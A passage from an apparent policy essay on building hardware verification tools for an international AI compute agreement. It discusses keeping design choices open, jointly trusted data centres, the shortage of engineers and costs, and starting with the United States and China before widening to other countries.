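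The lead government should keep its options open for as long as it can on the choices most likely to cause a refusal. These probably include the processor, the source of random numbers and control of the update keys. Engineers could put the processor on a replaceable module, as Britain and Norway did with the electronics in their radiation detector, and ask the rival about the other two before settling them. An early answer could make a 2.5-year redesign much shorter. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) similarly recommends first building an incomplete version of the whole system, with the authorities and precedents that would let governments close its gaps quickly once they had the political will.

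Some of the work is hard for one government to start alone. Scher and Thiergart warn that a data centre both sides trust to repeat the host's computations might take "years of collaboration". A government can build one by itself, but it can't make a rival trust it. If the two governments can cooperate on only a few projects, they have more reason to choose this facility than a power meter, which each can build alone and the other can easily test.

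The shortage of engineers is a bigger obstacle than money to running national and shared work side by side. Rodriguez and Cox report in a summary of Plan A that the first verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Research would cost much less. But two programmes that competed for the same few dozen specialists could both finish late.

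### Two governments first, many later

The calculation uses a single figure for acceptance, although the governments whose acceptance matters will change. The United States and China could begin an agreement by themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts bilateral checks first and a multilateral system later, as happened with nuclear weapons. Plan A would also begin with the two rivals and eventually include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario presented as a recommendation and not a prediction, the agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. That would leave several years for wider negotiations after the first tools were in place.

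If so, the first version of a tool needs to satisfy two governments quickly, and full multilateral legitimacy can come later. The delay from consulting dozens of countries would then come in the second stage, when an agreement was already slowing AI down and λ might be lower. But the founders would have to avoid a design that other countries could never accept. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that the international community will reject any hardware that lets one state control enforcement, regardless of its technical merit. A switch that lets the United States and China jointly turn off chips anywhere might meet the same objection, even though it satisfied both governments.

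Some other countries would also have to join early. IFP notes that American and Chinese developers both use large amounts of computing in third countries, and an agreement that ignored those data centres would leave an obvious loophole. The governments of those countries would be hosts from the first day, so a small group that wants to move quickly should choose its first members by where the chips are as well as by who owns them.
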